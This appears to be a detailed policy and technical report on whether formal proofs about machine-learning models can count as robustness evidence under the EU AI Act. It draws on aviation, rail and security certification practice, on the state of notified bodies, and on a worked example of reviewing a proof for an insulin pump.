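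The JRC favors a few horizontal standards for mostly practical reasons. One law covers very different products, and a small set of core requirements is easier to keep coherent and quicker to finish. The JRC also warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be counterproductive, and it is concerned about the burden on smaller companies. It accepts extra documents for particular sectors or technologies where necessary, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much the core standards should cover.

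The core could require every specification for a proof to state the property, the set of inputs and the treatment of undecided cases. Tamponi and colleagues are right that numerical limits belong in sector documents rather than the core, because no single limit suits both pixel brightness and personal income. But the core standard on robustness has no listed draft yet, so the providers of the first products will probably have to choose their own limits.

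### Who chooses the specification

The main objection to proofs as legal evidence is that they depend on a legal and social judgement about which changes a system must withstand and how much its output may move. If a company treats 5,000 euros of extra debt as too small to matter, it has made a decision about how to treat borrowers, and the proof does not test whether that decision is right.

Research on verification supports the objection. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition, so researchers use small regions around the training examples. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the field has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, mainly local robustness. A specification that is easy to write may therefore not match the real risk well. *Adversarial Training for Tabular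 Credit Scoring* (2026) says that the attacks it tested on loan data don't fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly change, what they gain by it or how lenders check their claims.

A small difference in the chosen limit can also decide whether a model passes. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used a solver to check models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One rule was that a model must not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. Earlier research had found the surface effects negligible beyond 3 to 4 metres, and Kumar chose 5 to be cautious. The most constrained model broke the rule at 5.003 metres, where it predicted a 50.3 per cent probability of sliding, so it might have passed with a slightly deeper limit.

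A provider can't avoid the judgement by trying to prove that a protected characteristic has no effect at all on the output. Wurm considers this the wrong specification for a trained model, because almost any correlation in the training data will make the model fail it, typically by a negligible margin. People want the characteristic to have no appreciable effect, and someone has to define "appreciable".

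The usual reply, which is mostly true, is that testing requires the same choices. A company that tests how its model handles typing errors has to decide which errors to include, how many, and what failure rate to accept. A random sample of real applications is a partial exception, because it contains errors at their natural frequency and the company doesn't have to list them. The company still has to choose which population to sample and what pass mark to set.

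A better reply is that a specification puts the choice in writing. A consumer organisation can read "debt may rise by 5,000 euros" and object to it, whereas the same judgement is very hard to find in a test set of 10,000 altered applications. This works only if outsiders can see the specification, and under internal control they normally can't. The formula must also match the written requirement. *The CAISAR Platform* warns that the program someone proves correct may differ from the one they specified. For example, if the network measures debt in units of 50,000 euros, 5,000 euros is 0.1, and typing 0.01 instead could produce a valid proof about changes of 500 euros.

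So the objection limits what a proof can show, but it isn't a reason to refuse one. It is weakest where people agreed on the rule long before anyone trained the model. Tan calls the rule that more debt must never improve a credit rating "normative rather than statistical", meaning that a model that breaks it is unacceptable however accurate. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) cites a related expectation from the European Banking Authority that banks using internal models to calculate their capital should check that each risk factor's effect makes economic sense. That is weaker than requiring a proof, and it comes from banking supervision instead of the AI Act, but it gives a provider an outside reason for its specification.

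### Where proof fits best

The best candidates for provable properties are rules about which direction a model's output may move when an input increases. For example, Kumar's solver proved that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. The proof took 480 seconds for a whole ensemble of 100 trees, while checking the trees one by one took 0.6 seconds in total.

A provider can also build the rule into the model. Tan's features summarise a borrower's monthly balances x₁, x₂ and so on in two numbers, a fading total e and a record of the worst month m:

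e_t = α·e_{t−1} + g₁(x_t), m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t))

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and g₁ and g₂ are functions that never fall as the balance rises. If any month's balance rises, neither e nor m can fall, and the risk score never falls when either of them rises. This argument doesn't depend on the values that training produces, so it covers every retrained version, as long as the software enforces the constraints.

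The rule can reduce accuracy. In Kumar's experiment, forcing three of the four inputs to act in the right direction reduced accuracy from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent, and the model still broke three of the four rules. Tan reports a negligible loss in an earlier study, but on artificial data that obeyed the rule. A company has to measure the loss on its own data. If the loss is too large, a weaker rule may be enough. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) gives the example of proving that a loan decision changes from refusal to approval only once as an applicant's credit score rises.

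If a model breaks a rule only for some inputs, a runtime monitor can keep those inputs away from it. The monitor is a small program that checks each case before the model decides, and its conditions have to be chosen carefully. In the small credit network from the section on proofs, the score sometimes falls as income rises. For applicants who owe 20,000 euros, this happens between incomes of 10,000 and 40,000 euros. Sending everyone in that range to a human would not be enough to satisfy the rule, because the network would still approve an applicant who earns 5,000 euros and refuse one who earns 45,000.

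A monitor that refers everyone who owes more than 12,500 euros does work. Below that debt, h₂ (which lowers the score as income rises) can become active only when h₁ (which raises it) is already active, and the two effects cancel. The rule about income therefore holds for every automated decision. But the network also approves everyone the monitor lets through, including people with no income, so the bank still needs a better model.

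Input limits and fallback software are easier, because people write them by hand and can specify exactly what they should do. A provider can prove that no application with a missing or impossible value ever gets an automated decision, however complex the model behind the check is.

### One credit-scoring system, row by row

Suppose the company's real product gives applicants a score from 0 to 1,000 and approves those who score at least 600. A few hundred small decision trees calculate the score from 25 numbers, ordinary software checks the form, and analysts handle referrals. The company trained every tree so that a higher income can't lower the score.

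To show the "appropriate level" the Act requires, the company tries to prove that a 2 per cent error in income changes an applicant's score by no more than 15 points. Decision trees change the score in steps, so an applicant whose income crosses 40,000 euros may gain 30 points at once. The verification tool returns such an applicant as a counterexample, and the company retrains the model with smaller steps until the proof succeeds. The company also has to justify the 15-point limit, perhaps by showing that smaller changes in score rarely alter an applicant's outcome.

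To show consistency, the provider repeats its proofs after each quarterly retraining and also proves that no valid application's credit score changes by more than 50 points between releases. It uses a fresh sample of repayments to check whether the model still predicts well. The declared accuracy comes entirely from test data, with separate figures for groups such as the self-employed.

Resilience to errors includes errors too large for a proof about small perturbations to cover. Some applicants enter their monthly income in the yearly box, which makes it twelve times too low. The company shouldn't try to prove that the score stays the same, because someone who really earns a twelfth as much should get a lower one. Instead, as part of the fail-safe plan, the form can refer anyone who reports a full-time job and an implausibly low income to an analyst. The company can prove that this referral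 always happens, but not that the analysts will decide well or before the applicant loses the flat.

The worst feedback loop comes from missing data. The company learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if the model wrongly refuses a group, the company never gets the repayment data it needs to correct the model. No proof about the model can supply that data, but the company could collect some by approving a small random share of applicants who score just below 600 and seeing how many repay.

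The rule that a higher income never lowers the score also helps prove resistance to attacks. Suppose applicants can overstate their income by up to 10 per cent without being caught, and all the other inputs come from a credit register they can't alter. Under the rule, no smaller overstatement can raise the score more than the full 10 per cent does. The company can therefore take 1,000 refused applications and rerun each once with 10 per cent more income. If 40 are now approved, the other 960 are proved safe against every smaller overstatement too. The company can also rerun approved applications with the income reduced to undo a 10 per cent overstatement, and ask for payslips from applicants who would be refused at the lower income.

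### The same exercise with a language model

Most of these proofs are not possible if the system relies on a large language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for checking such systems against the Act. For Article 15, it draws on the recitals, including the one on consistent performance. For a model that ranks CVs, consistency would mean two versions of a CV with the same content get about the same rank. Nobody has a formal definition of "the same content", so the provider can't specify the set of inputs or prove anything about it.

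The provider can still prove properties of the software around the model. One program can reject any answer that isn't a number from 0 to 100 and pass the case to a recruiter. Another can delete names and photographs, so that CVs that differ only in those reach the model as identical text, though a mention of a women's chess club would still get through. The provider could also limit the language model to extracting a few facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and leave the ranking to a small model like the credit scorer. It could then prove that more experience never lowers a candidate's rank, but it would have to test how often the language model misreads CVs.

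## How aviation and other safety sectors credit formal proof

In civil aviation, a software developer can replace certain tests with formal proofs and still get an aircraft certified. The rules are in DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software, and DO-333, its supplement on formal methods. Both date from 2011 and were designed for conventional programs, which people write line by line from written requirements. Regulators and manufacturers are now deciding how much of this approach can work for neural networks.

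### What a proof can replace

DO-178C requires developers to meet objectives such as showing that the finished program complies with its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Developers traditionally met most of these by testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that a project can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, so the industry had a strong reason to seek alternatives. Under DO-333, formal methods can play a minor part or be "the primary source of evidence" for many of the objectives.

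Suppose a function turns the position of the pilot's lever into a flap angle and must never command more than 40 degrees. A tester tries selected lever positions, including impossible ones that a faulty sensor might report. A proof covers every position, and the developer can claim credit for it toward the same objective as the tests.

Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the standard that formal methods had to reach as "at least as good as" the conventional approach. The AI Act has a similar rule for providers that depart from common specifications, but it doesn't explain how to compare a proof with a test. Aviation does so through specific conditions:

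- The method must be sound. Moy and Ledinot write that DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools, so the false proofs that two leading network verifiers produced in the 2025 competition would be a serious problem.
- The developer must know, understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- If the developer proves a property of the source code, it must also show that the property survives translation into the program the computer runs.
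- Tests of the software on the target computer remain compulsory, because a proof about code doesn't cover the hardware or its timing.

The developer also has to replace a check that only works for tests. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, to find missing tests and code that serves no requirement. A proof doesn't execute anything, so DO-333 has four substitutes. The first three rows below suit a small conventional function well, but a trained network fails most of them:

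| What the developer must show | Flap function | Credit-scoring network |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covers every requirement, with justified assumptions | Yes, by proof | Yes, for properties that someone has specified |
| The requirements state an output for every input | A few rules cover every lever position | Nobody can state the right score for every applicant |
| No unintended link between inputs and outputs | The angle depends only on listed inputs | Nearly every input affects the score |
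| No code without a requirement | A reviewer can match each line to a requirement | No single weight matches a requirement |

For the last of these, even DO-333, the standard most favourable to proof, excludes formal analysis and requires a review or another kind of analysis, so people still have to do some of the work.

Returning to structural coverage wouldn't help with a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that tests reach 100 per cent coverage too easily for it to reveal unintended behaviour. Almost any single input makes the computer perform all the network's multiplications. Cofer, who works at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, therefore treats unintended behaviour from training as the main gap in the existing rules.

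### Practice at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus used proofs before DO-333 existed. Its engineers write the requirements for each small function as logical formulas, then write the function in the programming language C. A tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies the formulas. Moy and Ledinot report that this "unit proof" replaced some tests on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Airbus first had to get the certification authorities to agree to it as an alternative method, because the previous version of the standard didn't provide for it.

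Airbus still tests how the functions work together, partly because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. Even with the additional checks, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can repeat the proofs automatically when the code changes. That advantage would also matter to a provider that retrains a model every quarter. However, the claim about effort comes from interested parties, since the article's five authors include employees of Airbus, Dassault-Aviation and AdaCore, which sells proof tools.

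Dassault-Aviation experimented with proving that its business jets' flight control software withstands abnormal inputs. The software units averaged about 50,000 lines, with a few hundred properties to prove. Abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values, proved about 85 per cent of them, and other proof tools handled the rest. The proofs improved on justifications that engineers had previously made by hand, not on tests, so Dassault couldn't compare the cost with testing.

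A proof tool can affect the product if engineers leave the logical formulas in the compiled code as checks. Military Embedded Systems describes guarding against this by running the integration tests with and without those checks and confirming that the outputs are identical. A provider could compare a verified network with the shipped version in the same way.

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* show that developers needed more than published rules before they would use proofs. NASA expected this, so in 2012 it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins for both applicants and certification authorities. AI assessors have had much less help of this kind.

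### ForMuLA: proofs about a bearing monitor

The closest machine-learning equivalent is ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a study that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. Its test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong estimate doesn't directly affect the flight controls.

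A companion paper by Collins researchers Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explains the method. The system uses a deep convolutional network, which detects patterns in neighbouring values. Its inputs are condition indicators, or measurements of the bearing's health, over a window of time.

The researchers turned several requirements into formal properties. One was stability (called sensitivity in the international standard on formal methods), meaning that a small change in the indicators can't move the estimate by more than a set limit. They also specified monotonicity, which they applied to an indicator's whole sequence of values over the window. For example, a rule might require that a bearing whose vibration rises faster never gets a longer estimated life. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports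 that the study also covered robustness and intended behaviour, and used statistical methods to check data quality.

Proving such a rule for every possible history of a bearing would have been too demanding, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local ones around the points in their test set. They wrote these as linear constraints for an existing network verifier. They used abstract interpretation to prove a property and simulations to look for a counterexample. The results confirmed that the approach worked on this network.

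The local proofs don't prove the property globally because they leave gaps between the test points. Suppose a simpler monitor had seven indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and each proof covered one unit either side of a point. Fifty well-placed points would cover one indicator, but covering every combination of values across all seven would take 50⁷ points, about 780 billion. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how much is lost in the replacement.

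EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better and apply more widely, especially for models with many inputs. The report recommends no particular tool. EASA endorsed the type of evidence, which falls well short of approving a product. Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cofer says the project's goals included getting formal methods proposed as an "anticipated means of compliance" and positioning the company as a technology leader.

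Outsiders can at least try to verify the bearing network themselves, because Collins contributed it to the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues still listed it among the benchmarks in 2025.

A second Collins project shows why a failed proof can be more useful than a successful one. Cofer describes how researchers used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They found that the network always turned away, as intended, when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but didn't turn away when the other aircraft approached head-on at the minimum distance. In flight demonstrations, a separate program compared the network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner and could switch between them. This arrangement protects the aircraft even when engineers can't prove enough about the network.

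### EASA's guidance and draft rules

EASA's guidance on AI comes closer to accepting proofs than anything CEN and CENELEC have published for the AI Act. The second issue of its concept paper (March 2024) sets objectives for "learning assurance", the evidence that a developer has properly managed its data, trained its model and verified the result. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the concept paper as an example of guidance advocating formal methods as a means of compliance, both during training and when verifying the final model. A means of compliance is one accepted way to meet an objective, so a developer can choose another.

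EASA also commissioned a research project, MLEAP, which used the ForMuLA results as an input. The project was meant to find concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, and EASA reports that it identified and assessed some methods and tools. Its three test cases were drone collision avoidance, speech recognition for air traffic control, and visual inspection for maintenance. Current verifiers are suited to systems with few numerical inputs, and only the collision avoidance case fits that description.

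EASA then moved from guidance to rulemaking, publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents the specifications as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. The consultation lasted three months and was the first step of a longer rulemaking task, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Under EASA's terms of reference, that task also includes acceptable means of compliance, where a developer would expect to find rules on credit for proofs.

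EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. It also extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. Properties of symbolic systems should often be easier to prove than those of neural networks, but advanced automation makes it more important to know what happens in rare cases.

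Developers still cannot tell from this which proof would receive which credit. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for learning assurance concepts but that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA (2026) took the same approach in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, suggesting that the authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's robustness and its ability to handle new inputs. The paper mentions robustness testing but not formal methods.

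The same paper has a sensible rule for AI-based tools. A tool needs official qualification if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the output. For an AI system that writes proofs, the rule would favour proofs that come with a checkable certificate.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

The industry standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is taking even longer. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart SAE is writing it. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop, the committee planned to publish the standard at the end of 2026.

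Cofer outlined the draft process in 2023, under its earlier number, AS6983. The developer defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions the model has to handle, and collects data that represent it. It then trains the model and verifies it, implements it by conventional methods, and shows that the version on the aircraft keeps the properties of the trained one. The verification stage covers three things:

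- Generalization is how the model handles new inputs inside its domain.
- Stability is whether small changes around the training points cause large changes in the output.
- Robustness is how the model behaves near the edge of its domain.

Most AI researchers use "local robustness" to mean roughly what the committee calls "stability", so a provider that copied an aviation file into its Article 15 documentation could appear to have proved a different property from the one it had proved.

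The outline required evidence of these properties, but the evidence didn't have to be a formal proof. For the first approvals, Cofer suggested two routes. Where failure would have only minor effects, the developer could test the network as a black box. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions, if the developer used formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Cofer excluded image inputs from the second route and thought that complex networks couldn't yet meet its objectives.

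Some simple systems can be checked more easily without a verification tool. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs so that the model only receives values from its training data. If the credit-scoring company rounded income to the nearest 1,000 euros and debt to the nearest 500, its two-input model would have only 10,201 possible cases. The company could test them all, which would prove as much about the rounded model as a verification tool could. With 25 inputs of ten values each, there would be 10²⁵ cases, which is too many to test, so the company would need a verification tool.

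### Rail, computer security and functional safety

European rail software standards recommend formal proof more strongly as risk increases. EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, lists formal proof as "recommended" at the two lower safety integrity levels and "highly recommended" at the two higher ones. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain what it used instead. The approved combinations of techniques still include testing. This would be a good model for an AI standard because providers of the riskiest systems would have to explain why they had no proof, but would not have to attempt one where proof is impossible.

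Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires formal methods at the top two of its seven assurance levels. From level 6, the developer must write a formal model of the product's security policy and prove properties of it. Level 7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design. These proofs don't reduce the testing required. Level 7 also has the most thorough testing, in which the evaluator repeats all the developer's tests.

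Unlike the aviation and rail standards, Common Criteria also has a legal connection to the AI Act. The EU based its first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, on Common Criteria, and an EUCC certificate can count towards the Act's cybersecurity requirement. A formally verified security chip could help a provider show that nobody can replace the model's weights. The chip's certificate wouldn't show that the model resists adversarial examples unless the evaluation had covered them.

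The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, on functional safety and AI, might eventually connect these traditions to machine learning. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Portail Qualité still listed the series as under development in July 2026, so providers can't yet rely on it for a settled position on formal methods. ELISA's slides mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which may matter to companies that use AI to write code or proofs.

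### How far the precedents carry over

The aviation precedent is strongest for the conventional software around a model. A program that rejects impossible values or refers an applicant to a human resembles the small functions that Airbus has proved for years. For such software, a provider can adopt DO-333's conditions almost unchanged and make a good case for dropping many of the unit tests. Proof of conventional code also meets the Commission's condition that a technique be accepted good practice.

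How far the aviation precedent applies to a trained model depends largely on the model's inputs. A credit model with 25 numerical inputs is closer to Cofer's simple network than to a camera system, though 25 is already a lot for a proof over the whole input range. A model that reads CVs is far from that simple case. Aviation engineers can also often define a safe output, for instance that one aircraft must turn away from another, while a lender can say only that certain patterns of scores are unacceptable. The precedent therefore supports counting a proof as evidence that the model follows a rule about income and scores, but not as evidence that the scores are right.

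Aviation and rail, like machinery since the 2026 amendment, are in the part of Annex I to which the AI Act applies only indirectly. For aviation, Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes certain rules under the EU's aviation regulation. An aircraft manufacturer will follow EASA's specifications, whereas a credit-scoring company must comply with Article 15 directly. No assessor outside aviation would have to follow EASA's final text, but it could still be influential because it would show how one EU body turned the same legal requirements into technical evidence.

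Aviation also relies on an authority that can challenge the evidence before the aircraft flies. Airbus had to persuade certification authorities that unit proof was good enough, and they could have refused. The credit-scoring company assesses itself, so no authority reviews its evidence beforehand. If it wants to cite DO-333 to justify replacing tests, it should have the specification and assumptions reviewed by someone who didn't write them and is free to reject the proof.

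## How notified bodies and other assessors examine AI systems

An aircraft maker must convince an authority before the aircraft flies, whereas under the AI Act an outside assessor examines the evidence before sale mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. As of early December 2026, no member state appears to have announced a notified body under the Act. The published descriptions of AI assessments concentrate on documents, company procedures and tests.

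### Accredited but not yet notified

Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. The official count comes from this list. A body could be listed without announcing it, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that the count is zero.

Two companies have completed an earlier step, accreditation. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. BSI (2026) followed two weeks later with a temporary accreditation. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted both accreditations, which cover remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

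Accreditation shows that a national accreditation body has checked a company's competence. To become a notified body, the company must apply to a member state's notifying authority. According to the unofficial copy of the Act on Springlex (2024), the application includes the accreditation certificate or, if the company has none, other evidence of its competence. Biometric Update described DEKRA as "officially authorized" to conduct assessments, which is a stronger claim than saying it is accredited. BSI says that it is accredited but does not call itself a notified body.

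Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation to start only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the requirements apply in August 2028. It predicted bottlenecks and warned that the delay in harmonised standards would make the assessments more complex. Assessors who are short of time will probably prefer the kinds of evidence they already know.

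The deadline for biometric systems is eight months earlier, in December 2027. Unless the Commission cites the missing standards before then, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body, and a shortage of these bodies could keep its product off the market.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council tried to speed up designation. Where a product law provides for it, an organisation can now make one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. If it already works under several product laws, it has to apply only once for a designation that covers all of them.

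Notified bodies for products such as medical devices and lifts can also assess the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, provided an authority has already checked their independence and their competence in AI. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The amendment's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If it ended then, it would expire about six months before the AI requirements apply to these products. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that applied in time can probably continue these assessments.

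For some systems, the notified body will act on the Commission's behalf. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a biometric system based on it, the AI Office is usually responsible for the outside assessment and must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

A new annex lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven codes cover product groups, three cover biometric systems, and others cover the technology, such as structured data, text, images or generative AI. No code covers a method of assessment, so a code for image systems shows that a body may assess them, but not that anyone there can interpret the output of a verification tool.

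Proofs work best for models with a few dozen numerical inputs, which fall under the code for "structured data". But Annex III systems of this kind, such as credit scoring, go through internal control, so no notified body examines them. The Annex III systems that may need a notified body are biometric. They process faces and voices, which have far too many inputs for a proof over the whole input range. Notified bodies are more likely to receive a useful proof for a product, such as a medical device that reads a few sensors.

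### What assessors say they examine

VDE, a German electrotechnical association that advises AI providers, describes the assessment in *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026). The assessor checks that the quality management system works in practice, that the data are representative and that the technical documentation is complete. The assessor also confirms that the system meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, but VDE doesn't explain how the assessor does this.

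For biometric systems, BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes an evaluation of technical documentation, quality management systems and "supporting evidence". BSI also sells a separate service that tests algorithms and datasets to check that a system performs as intended in real conditions. The German testing company TÜV SÜD offers an "Attestation of Conformity" for AI while the designation procedures are "still ongoing". Such a private attestation can help a provider prepare, but it can't replace a notified body's certificate.

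Neither VDE nor BSI mentions formal methods in its short descriptions for customers. This is weak evidence about their attitude, because the descriptions name few techniques. A proof could easily count as "supporting evidence".

No assessor is publicly known to have accepted or refused a formal proof as evidence under the Act. No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, so the lack of known cases doesn't suggest that assessors would refuse a proof.

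### A checklist of controls and tests

Buscemi and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, have published a much more detailed scheme. They group the Act's obligations for high-risk systems under 11 headings, divide those into 48 smaller requirements and assign 66 activities to them. Each activity is either a control or a test. Controls check how a company works or what safeguards exist, such as whether the company keeps version records. Tests evaluate the system empirically. They also label each activity by what it examines: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

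Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Article 15 has seven activities, five of which are tests:

| Topic | Activity | Type | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Stress testing with extreme loads or unusual cases | Test | Processes |
| Resilience | Detecting changes in the data over time | Test | Data, processes |
| Resilience | Causing faults on purpose in a realistic environment | Test | Processes |
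| Resilience | Spare components that take over after a failure | Control | Processes, product |
| Attacks | Red teaming, in which people attack the system to find weaknesses | Test | Processes, product |
| Fail-safe plans | Handing control to a human | Control | Processes, product |
| Accuracy | Calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches its performance | Test | Model |

Calibration is the only one of the seven that concerns the model itself, and it is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. A model that always reports 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but few people would rely on it. An assessor would have to look for accuracy figures under technical documentation, where one activity covers evidence of performance and robustness.

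None of the 66 activities is formal verification, but Buscemi and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard on formal methods, for three of them. The first is deciding whether a system is high-risk, although a proof about a neural network has no bearing on that classification under the Act. The second is outlining areas of risk. The third is compiling the evidence of performance and robustness, where a proof would naturally go. But they class that activity as a test, and a proof isn't empirical. An assessor who used the scheme as a checklist would have to broaden the category or add a new one. Buscemi and colleagues would presumably not object, since they call the scheme non-prescriptive and encourage others to extend it.

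The case study applies the method to a real system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The evidence for Article 15 included simulated heavy traffic, synthetic attacks and performance figures with confidence intervals. If the model fails or its confidence drops, the system is meant to fall back on simpler rules or human monitoring. The case study doesn't include a formal proof about those rules, though they look like a good candidate for one because the system uses features as simple as a message's time, identifier and length.

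### The draft conformity assessment framework

Notified bodies may eventually work from a common European standard, the draft prEN 18285 ("AI conformity assessment framework"). According to VDE, it covers the phases of an assessment, the roles of the provider and the assessor, audit depth, sampling and report templates. It also lists the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. Portail Qualité still listed the draft as under development in July 2026.

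The list of evidence types could greatly affect how much weight proofs receive. If the entry for robustness mentions only test reports, a notified body will need a reason to give weight to anything else, and its staff may not want to depart from their own template. Adding words such as "and formal verification results where available" would solve this. It is unclear from VDE's summary whether the drafters have considered it.

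Even if they add those words, prEN 18285 won't give a provider a presumption of conformity on robustness, because it covers how to assess a system and doesn't set the level of robustness required. The added words could still make proofs a normal part of the file.

### Reviewing a proof

Suppose a company makes an insulin pump in which a small neural network suggests each dose. Its four inputs are the patient's glucose reading, the recent change in that reading, the insulin still active in the body and the carbohydrates in the last meal. The company has a proof that whenever the glucose reading is between 40 and 70 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously low, the suggested dose is below the smallest amount the pump can deliver. A notified body has to decide how much weight to give this proof as evidence of conformity.

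An assessor should begin with the specification, because an error there makes the rest of the work pointless. If the system must detect low blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether 70 mg/dL is the right limit, and an engineer then has to check that the formula matches the written requirement. Suppose someone set the valid range as 40 to 400 mg/dL but entered the upper limit for low readings as 3.9, which is 70 mg/dL converted to mmol/L. No reading is both above 40 and below 3.9, so the set of inputs is empty. A sound tool will correctly report that the property holds for every input in the set, but the proof will show nothing about how the system handles low readings.

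Two quick checks catch this kind of mistake. The assessor can ask for a few concrete inputs that meet the specification's conditions, and will find that none exist. The assessor can also ask the company to verify something false, such as that the pump gives no insulin at any reading up to 250. If the tool "proves" that too, something is wrong with the specification or the tool.

Next, the assessor has to confirm that the proof applies to the network in the pump. The company can compute a checksum of the weights when it runs the proof, and the assessor can compare it with the checksum of the weights on a finished pump. If the two differ, for instance because the pump uses a quantised version, the company has to repeat the proof for the version on the pump. The version records that Buscemi and colleagues list as a control would help because they link each release to its data and weights.

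The assessor should also review the verification tool itself. They should ask for its version, settings and list of known bugs, and ask whether it rounds numbers safely. The assessor can also test whether the tool finds known counterexamples in some networks. Confirming the result with a second tool adds real assurance only if that tool works differently and doesn't rely on the same optimisation program.

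The assessor should also run the network on a million random inputs from the proved region, because a single dose above the limit would refute the proof. This takes very little time for a network this small.

A valid proof can still leave patients at risk if it doesn't cover every output the sensor can give. Many glucose sensors display "low" instead of a number when the reading falls below 40. The proof covers only readings of 40 and above, so it leaves out the most dangerous ones. Ordinary software in the pump has to stop the insulin when the sensor displays "low", and the company needs separate evidence that it does.

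The tool may also time out on part of the region. Suppose it divided the region into 5,000 boxes, proved 4,950 of them and ran out of time on 50. Those 50 boxes are 1 per cent of the possible combinations, but not necessarily 1 per cent of patients' actual readings. If they cover readings just below 70 after a meal, they might contain 8 per cent of all low readings in the company's patient data. The assessor should ask what share of the low readings falls in the undecided boxes.

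The company could run more computation or tests on those boxes. It could also add a few lines of code that block every dose when the reading is below 70, and the assessor might reasonably ask why it didn't do that from the start. A proof about the network is more useful for rules that such a guard can't enforce so easily, such as the rule that a higher reading never leads to a lower dose when the other inputs stay the same.

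Finally, the assessor should rerun the proof. If the assessor reruns a random sample of 300 of the 4,950 proved boxes and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the 4,950 are wrong. Nearly 50 boxes could still be wrong, and any of them could contain a dangerous dose, so a claim about a whole region needs a full rerun. Sampling is more suitable for certified accuracy. If a provider reports a certified accuracy of 70 per cent on 1,000 test cases, and up to 1 per cent of the 700 proofs are false, the true figure is still at least 69.3 per cent.

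If all the checks succeed, the notified body can accept the proof for this property, this version of the network and this range of readings. It still needs clinical and test evidence that the pump gives the right dose in all other situations.

### Skills, weights, cost and retraining

The most serious obstacle is a shortage of people who can do such a review. Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to have staff who know the relevant types of AI, but it does not require knowledge of formal verification. The companies they assess may be no better prepared. Tim McGarr of BSI says in *How to prepare for conformity assessments related to the EU AI Act* that makers of medical devices are used to this level of scrutiny, while people from a technology background are "not used to being regulated in this way at all".

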